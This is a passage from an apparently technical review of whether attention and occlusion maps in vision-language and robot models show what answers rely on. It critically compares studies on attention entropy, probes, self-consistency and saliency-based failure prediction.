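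Guo and colleagues tested location more directly by transplanting attention. They studied VLMs that, before answering, produce internal "latent" tokens, which some researchers regard as a visual sketchpad. In several of these models, attention to the image was more concentrated during the latent tokens than during the answer. The researchers selected V\* questions that a model answered correctly only with latent tokens. They then removed those tokens and, in selected layers, redistributed the answer's attention across the image patches without changing its total.

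| Model | Questions | Pattern from the latent tokens | Equally concentrated, random places | On the target object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47% | 42% | 60% |
| MVH-RL | 18 | 39% | 33% | 56% |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36% | 33% | 49% |

The percentages are the share of lost answers that each pattern recovered. The transplant recovered a substantial number, so changing attention can change answers. But concentrating attention on random places recovered nearly as many. The differences of 3 to 6 points had confidence intervals that included zero, although a test with so few questions could have missed a real advantage.

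Even the random pattern's success may have little to do with better perception, because all the selected answers were wrong before the change. On a four-option question, a model that switches from a wrong answer to another option at random will be right a third of the time. Directing attention to the target recovered 16 to 23 points more than the random pattern, which suggests that location matters. The latent tokens' own pattern had no clear advantage over the random one, so a map of it would be poor evidence of where the useful information was.

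### Fills and unfamiliar images

A test that hides part of an image must replace it with something. On an X-ray, a black square over air-filled lung changes little, but a grey one can resemble the opacity that a radiologist would report as pneumonia, and so add evidence instead of removing it. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested for this in CheXagent by blurring the annotated region instead of filling it with grey. The effect on VinDr-CXR rose from 0.568 to 0.692, so the grey fill had not created it. Blurring made little difference to the deletion tests in *AnswerMap*, where the figure for its own maps on TextVQA changed from 53.4 to 54.0 per cent.

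An editing model such as RadEdit can produce more natural images by replacing a finding with healthy tissue. But Xiong and colleagues found that MedFocus matched the experts' boxes better with black boxes (37.9 per cent overlap) than with RadEdit (32.3 per cent). Black boxes may disturb the model more and so give a clearer signal. The comparison measures agreement with the experts' boxes, so it does not establish which fill measures reliance more accurately. RadEdit may also leave traces of the finding or change something else.

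Hiding an equally large region elsewhere in the image partly controls for the effect of unfamiliar images. If any grey square disrupted the model's output, the random squares would too. The control is incomplete because the same square can look ordinary in one part of an image and out of place in another.

### Redundant evidence and combinations of patches

Ordinary occlusion measures whether a region is necessary when everything else remains visible. *AnswerMap* contrasts this with sufficiency, whether a region is enough on its own. Redundancy can hide a region's importance, as with the model that can judge heart size from either edge. Hiding one of 256 patches leaves most of the heart's outline in place, so every patch of the heart could score close to zero. The patches with the largest effects might lie elsewhere, and a map that faithfully highlighted the heart would then correlate poorly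 with the occlusion map.

This could explain some of the results for MedGemma. The model barely responded when Sadanandan and Behzadan hid random parts of the image with RISE. They attribute the nearly uniform RISE maps, which had correlations of about 0.01 with the occlusion map, to this weak response. The model may have made little use of the image, or the visible parts may always have contained enough evidence. Hiding the whole heart could distinguish these cases.

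Hiding regions together also shows how they interact. The calculation is the one Ky and colleagues used for patches and words, applied to two image regions. The interaction is negative if either region alone is enough for the answer, positive if the model needs both, and zero if the two effects add up. Testing all pairs of 256 patches would take 32,640 runs per image, not counting groups of three. With 11 anatomical regions there are only 55 pairs, so an experimenter can test them all but would miss differences within a region.

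### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to address the problem of unfamiliar images in tests of image classifiers. The experimenter makes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a uniform colour, and trains a new model on the altered images. If the maps identified the important pixels, the new model should be much less accurate than the original, and less accurate than a model retrained after random pixels were removed. Because the new model was trained on altered images, their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy.

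ROAR is flawed because it tests a retrained model rather than the original. Suppose that a classifier recognises cardiomegaly from the heart, and that a hospital label in the corner predicts the diagnosis equally well. A faithful map highlights the heart. When ROAR removes the heart from the images and retrains, the new model learns to use the label and remains just as accurate, so the faithful map fails the test. ROAR measures whether the remaining pixels contain enough information to learn the task, which is a different construct from the original model's reliance on the removed pixels.

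The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. If the map follows the outline of the heart, the blank area is wider in patients with cardiomegaly, and the newly trained model can estimate the heart's width from it. Testing VLMs this way also takes a lot of compute, because each saliency method and each amount of removal requires another round of training.

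## Whether maps predict correct answers and robust behaviour

People who use a model rarely run experiments on it. A radiologist who sees a map highlighting the heart has to decide whether to accept the model's answer, so the map would be most useful if it looked different when the model was wrong. To test this without altering the images, researchers can collect many answers, compute a score from each map, and check whether the scores predict which answers are correct.

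### Why grounding and correctness can come apart

Even a perfect measure of grounding could predict correctness poorly. In a hypothetical example, a VLM answers 100 questions about X-rays, grounding 60 answers in the right evidence and taking the other 40 from the wording of the question.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 45 | 15 |
| Not grounded | 24 | 16 |

The model sometimes misjudges what it sees, so its grounded answers are right only 75 per cent of the time. Its other answers are guesses, which are right 60 per cent of the time because "no" is usually the correct answer. The correlation between grounding and correctness is only 0.16, and it would be zero if the guesses were also right 75 per cent of the time.

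A score can also predict correctness without measuring grounding. If maps were sharper for easy questions, their sharpness would predict correct answers even if the highlighted regions had no effect on the answers. Discriminant evidence, such as a check that the score doesn't merely follow the model's confidence, helps rule this out.

A map that does not predict whether an answer is correct is a poor reason to trust that answer. It could still show which parts of the input the model attended to, or even which parts the answer relied on.

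### Sharp maps and correct answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that a VLM is more reliable when its attention is concentrated. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, they averaged each layer's attention over heads and answer tokens, then used entropy to measure how spread out it was. They used the same entropy formula as Kang and colleagues, but applied it to each patch's share of the attention within the image instead of to clusters.

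The entropy of attention over LLaVA's 576 patches ranges from 0, when all the attention is on one patch, to about 6.4, when it is spread evenly. A second measure takes the highest-scoring patches that together hold 30 per cent of the attention, groups adjacent ones into clusters, and counts the clusters beyond the first.

On 3,090 pooled cases, the number of extra clusters had a correlation of 0.001 with correctness, and entropy had a correlation of −0.012. The 95 per cent confidence intervals extended no further than 0.05 from zero, so the study was large enough to detect even a weak linear relationship. (The three question sets also add up to 3,090, so the pooled figure seems to count each question once, although three models answered them.)

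Pooling different kinds of question could hide relationships that differ between them. About a third of the cases were counting questions, and a good map for "How many players are there?" should have several clusters. Scattered attention may be appropriate for questions about a whole scene, such as whether it is a rainy day. Mann and colleagues found scattered attention in about 22 per cent of the correct answers they examined, mostly for such questions.

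But pooling does not fully explain the result. POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, contains no counting questions. On its 1,000 hardest questions, the attention measures had an AUC between 0.501 and 0.505. AUC is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A more important limitation is that neither measure depends on where the attention falls. In one of the paper's examples, PaliGemma answered "no" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, although the collar was clearly visible. The map's entropy was 0.321, equivalent to an even spread over about 1.4 patches. According to the paper, this attention was on the dog, but a single attention sink in the background could produce the same entropy. The correlations are therefore strong evidence against trusting an answer because its map is concentrated,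 but they do not test whether attention on the right region predicts a correct answer.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the same correlations and confidence intervals for the same three models and 3,090 cases. The two papers share several authors and a code repository, so they count as one study. Some of their results differ. For example, a classifier that predicts PaliGemma's correctness on a set of open-ended questions has an AUROC of 0.834 in the first paper and 0.738 in the second.

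Both papers also describe a test of whether the models use the patches that receive the most attention. Masking the top 30 per cent lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. The models clearly used information in those patches, but neither paper reports a comparison with masking a random 30 per cent, and random deletions also changed some answers in *AnswerMap*'s tests. The masking result is therefore only weak evidence that these maps show what an answer relied on.

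### Better predictors than sharpness

Mann and colleagues compared attention with several other predictors of correctness on POPE. One was self-consistency, the share of ten sampled answers to a question that agreed with the most common answer. Another was a hidden-state probe, a classifier trained on the model's internal vector at one layer to predict whether the answer is correct. For LLaVA, they also trained a small neural network on the attention maps from all 32 layers. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor.

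| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and clusters of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Network trained on all attention maps | 0.725 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Self-consistency | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The 0.725 result shows that LLaVA's attention contains some information about whether its answers are correct. The network received 18,432 numbers, the attention to each of 576 patches in each of 32 layers, so it could use the locations that entropy ignores. A person looking at one averaged heatmap could not extract the same information. The result also doesn't show that the network learned to recognise grounding. For example, if LLaVA is wrong more often when it says "yes", a network that only learned to tell "yes"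 maps from "no" maps would still predict some of LLaVA's errors.

The hidden-state probe did best for two of the three models. For PaliGemma, it did worse than self-consistency, and on two other sets of questions it also did worse than the model's own confidence. The probe's performance depends on how researchers build it. For example, a linear probe on LLaVA's last layer scored only 0.620. Self-consistency needs no training on labelled answers but takes ten times as much computation. When all ten samples agreed, the answer was right 90.8 per cent of the time.

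These predictors would be more useful than a sharp heatmap for deciding which answers to check, but they do not measure grounding either. A model that always answers from the wording of the question could give the same answer ten times and would often be right.

### Attention on the evidence behind wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, examined where attention falls, which entropy does not measure. They used questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence, and compared attention inside and outside the boxes in each layer. The deeper layers gave the evidence more attention per token than the rest of the image, whether the answer was correct or wrong. Some of the wrong answers were refusals even though the evidence was present, and others named something that was not there.

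If attention falls on the evidence whether the answer is right or wrong, users cannot identify the right answers from a map that highlights the evidence. This agrees with the near-zero correlations and extends the finding to where attention falls. However, Liu and colleagues present the comparison as curves averaged over many questions and do not report how well attention inside the box predicts correctness. Averaging could hide a modest difference between right and wrong answers.

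The title's claim that the models "see" the evidence is also stronger than the data support. High attention to a line of small print does not show that the model read it correctly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a similar failure with pairs of images that differ in small ways. In one example, the attention map highlights the part that changed, but the model describes the change incorrectly. Such cases support reading a map as a record of where the model attended, but they leave open whether the wrong answer relied on that region.

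Liu and colleagues used the maps to improve the answers. They first measured how well each layer's attention separated evidence patches from others on 100 annotated questions, and selected the best tenth of the layers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the selected layers had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 over all layers. For each new question, they averaged the attention of the selected layers and smoothed the result. They then darkened the image wherever attention was low:

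$$\text{new brightness} = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e\big) \times \text{old brightness}$$

Here $e$ is the map's score at that point, from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. A pixel keeps its full brightness at a score of 1 and loses half of it at 0. The model then answered the question again with the altered image.

If a patch scored more than ten times as high as each of its neighbours, they also replaced its score with the neighbours' average before smoothing. They say these isolated patches score highly because they superficially resemble the evidence, but many could be attention sinks. Skipping this step lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

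The full method raised accuracy for all eight VLMs tested on four sets of questions, most of them about text in images. The Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, rising from 38.5 to 49.6 per cent. But extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models took too much memory, so Liu and colleagues gave these models images highlighted with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention. Their gains show that Qwen's map is useful to other models, but don't establish whether LLaVA-NeXT had located the evidence itself and failed to use it.

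The altered images also came with a different prompt, which instructed the model to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. That instruction alone could help on questions whose answers are printed in the image. A simpler instruction to focus on the relevant evidence changed accuracy by less than one point, but it did not restrict the model's words. Skipping the selection of layers lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, which is better evidence that the map mattered. A test with the same prompt and a randomly placed highlight would separate the effects of the prompt and the map more clearly.

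As with the crops made from cleaned attention maps, the improvement suggests that the model used too little of the evidence the map highlighted when it gave its first answer.

### Whether an answer follows the image or a document

The total amount of attention on an image may be more informative than its shape. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) gave four VLMs a photograph and a retrieved document, a short text that may help answer the question. In the conflict condition, the document made a false claim close to the truth, such as the wrong colour for a bus, so an answer that followed the text was wrong.

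For each question, they recorded the visual share. This is the attention from the last token of the prompt to the image, divided by that token's total attention to the image and all the text after it. They left out tokens before the image because these often act as attention sinks. They then averaged the share over layers and tested whether a low share predicted that the answer would follow the text. The table also shows how the share in the later layers changed when a false document replaced a correct one.

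| Model | Answers that followed the text | AUROC of a low visual share | Change in late-layer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 35% | 0.69 | +0.038 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47% | 0.77 | +0.039 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 62% | 0.71 | +0.011 |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 70% | 0.77 | −0.010 |

With 2,000 questions per model, this is good evidence that the visual share predicts which source an answer follows. The two models whose answers most often followed the image also put more attention on it when the document was false, although four models are too few to establish a general pattern. An ordinary heatmap would not show any of this, because rescaling removes the total attention on the image.

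The prediction is far from perfect, and differences between questions could explain some of its success. A longer document has more tokens that can receive attention, and a small object might both receive less attention and be harder to recognise. Basavaraj and Chandel draw no causal conclusion.

A model can also appear to follow the text when it only prefers the answer that the text gives. Some questions came in matched pairs. In one pair, for example, the first photograph showed a red bus with a document that said orange, and the second showed an orange bus with a document that said red. In 28 to 41 per cent of the 816 pairs, a model gave the same answer both times, which suggests that it preferred that answer whatever the source. A low visual share might partly predict this preference.

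Basavaraj and Chandel also found that between 34.8 and 71.4 per cent of the answers that were correct with an accurate document changed to the false claim when the document was false. They conclude that these correct answers were not grounded in the image. That conclusion is too strong, because either the image or the accurate document alone could have been enough. When either source is enough, as with the two edges of the heart, it can be hard to tell which one an answer relies on.

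They also tested whether the models gave each source appropriate weight. They measured how strongly a model favoured the document's claim over the image's answer with the image alone ($x_I$), with the document alone ($x_T$) and with both ($y$), after subtracting its preference when it had neither. They then fitted

$$y = w_I x_I + w_T x_T$$

If the sources are independent, an ideal observer adds $x_I$ and $x_T$, so both weights are 1. Suppose $x_I = -2.2$, in favour of the image, and $x_T = 2$, in favour of the document. The ideal sum is −0.2, which favours the image. LLaVA-1.6 had weights of 0.63 for the image and 0.78 for the text, which give $-1.39 + 1.56 = 0.17$, so it favours the document. These weights measure how much the models use each source from their answers, without any map. This makes them more direct evidence of reliance than the visual share, but they do not show which part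 of the image a model used.

### Predicting whether a robot will succeed

The most favourable result comes from a map that depends on interventions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, studied the robot model π0.5. They blurred random parts of the camera images 100 times and recorded how much the planned movement changed:

$$\delta_k = \lVert \hat{a}_k - a \rVert^2$$

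Here $a$ is the movement the policy plans from the original images, and $\hat{a}_k$ is the movement it plans after pattern $k$ is blurred. A patch's score is approximately the average of $\delta_k$ over the patterns that blurred it, as in RISE. The researchers then calculated the proportion of the highest-scoring patches that lay on irrelevant regions, such as the wall, reflections or objects with no role in the task. This proportion should be near zero for a policy that relies on relevant regions.

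They tested the policy on 41 simulated tasks, 23 of them absent from its training. Each task had 25 trials under each of five random seeds, which gave 205 data points from 5,125 trials. The proportion on irrelevant regions correlated at −0.77 with the success rate, so the robot tended to fail more often on tasks where its movements depended more on irrelevant parts of the image. The squared correlation is 0.59, a far stronger relationship than any between correctness and the sharpness of attention.

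The relationship may be weaker than the analysis suggests. Zhang and colleagues tried five cut-offs for the highest-scoring patches, and −0.77 is the strongest of the five results. The 205 points also come from only 41 tasks, so they are not independent.

Combining familiar and unfamiliar tasks is a bigger problem. Suppose the robot usually succeeds on familiar tasks and mostly ignores the background, but on unfamiliar tasks it usually fails and every part of the image affects its movements. The combined correlation would be strongly negative even if the score could not predict which unfamiliar tasks the robot would complete. Separate correlations for the two groups would show whether the score helps predict success once we know whether a task is familiar.

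The score measures reliance by construction, at least for blurring, so its map is better evidence of reliance than an attention map is. The correlation is also some evidence that reliance on irrelevant regions is associated with poor performance under changed conditions. But it applies only to one policy and to average success on a task, so a user could not assume that the map from a single attempt would show whether that attempt would fail.

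Zhang and colleagues also compared their maps with attention maps when they altered irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes. Changes in their maps correlated with changes in the robot's movements at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. This test favours their method, which is itself based on changes in movement. Each map takes 5.18 seconds to produce, while the robot plans a movement in 0.08 seconds, so the method is suitable for testing a policy before use but not for monitoring a robot while it works.

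Attention may still help with monitoring. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that summaries of π0.5's attention to the image help to predict whether it will fail a task. As with the VLMs, a signal from the model's internal activations was a stronger predictor, in this case the confidence of a probe that reads the direction of movement from them.
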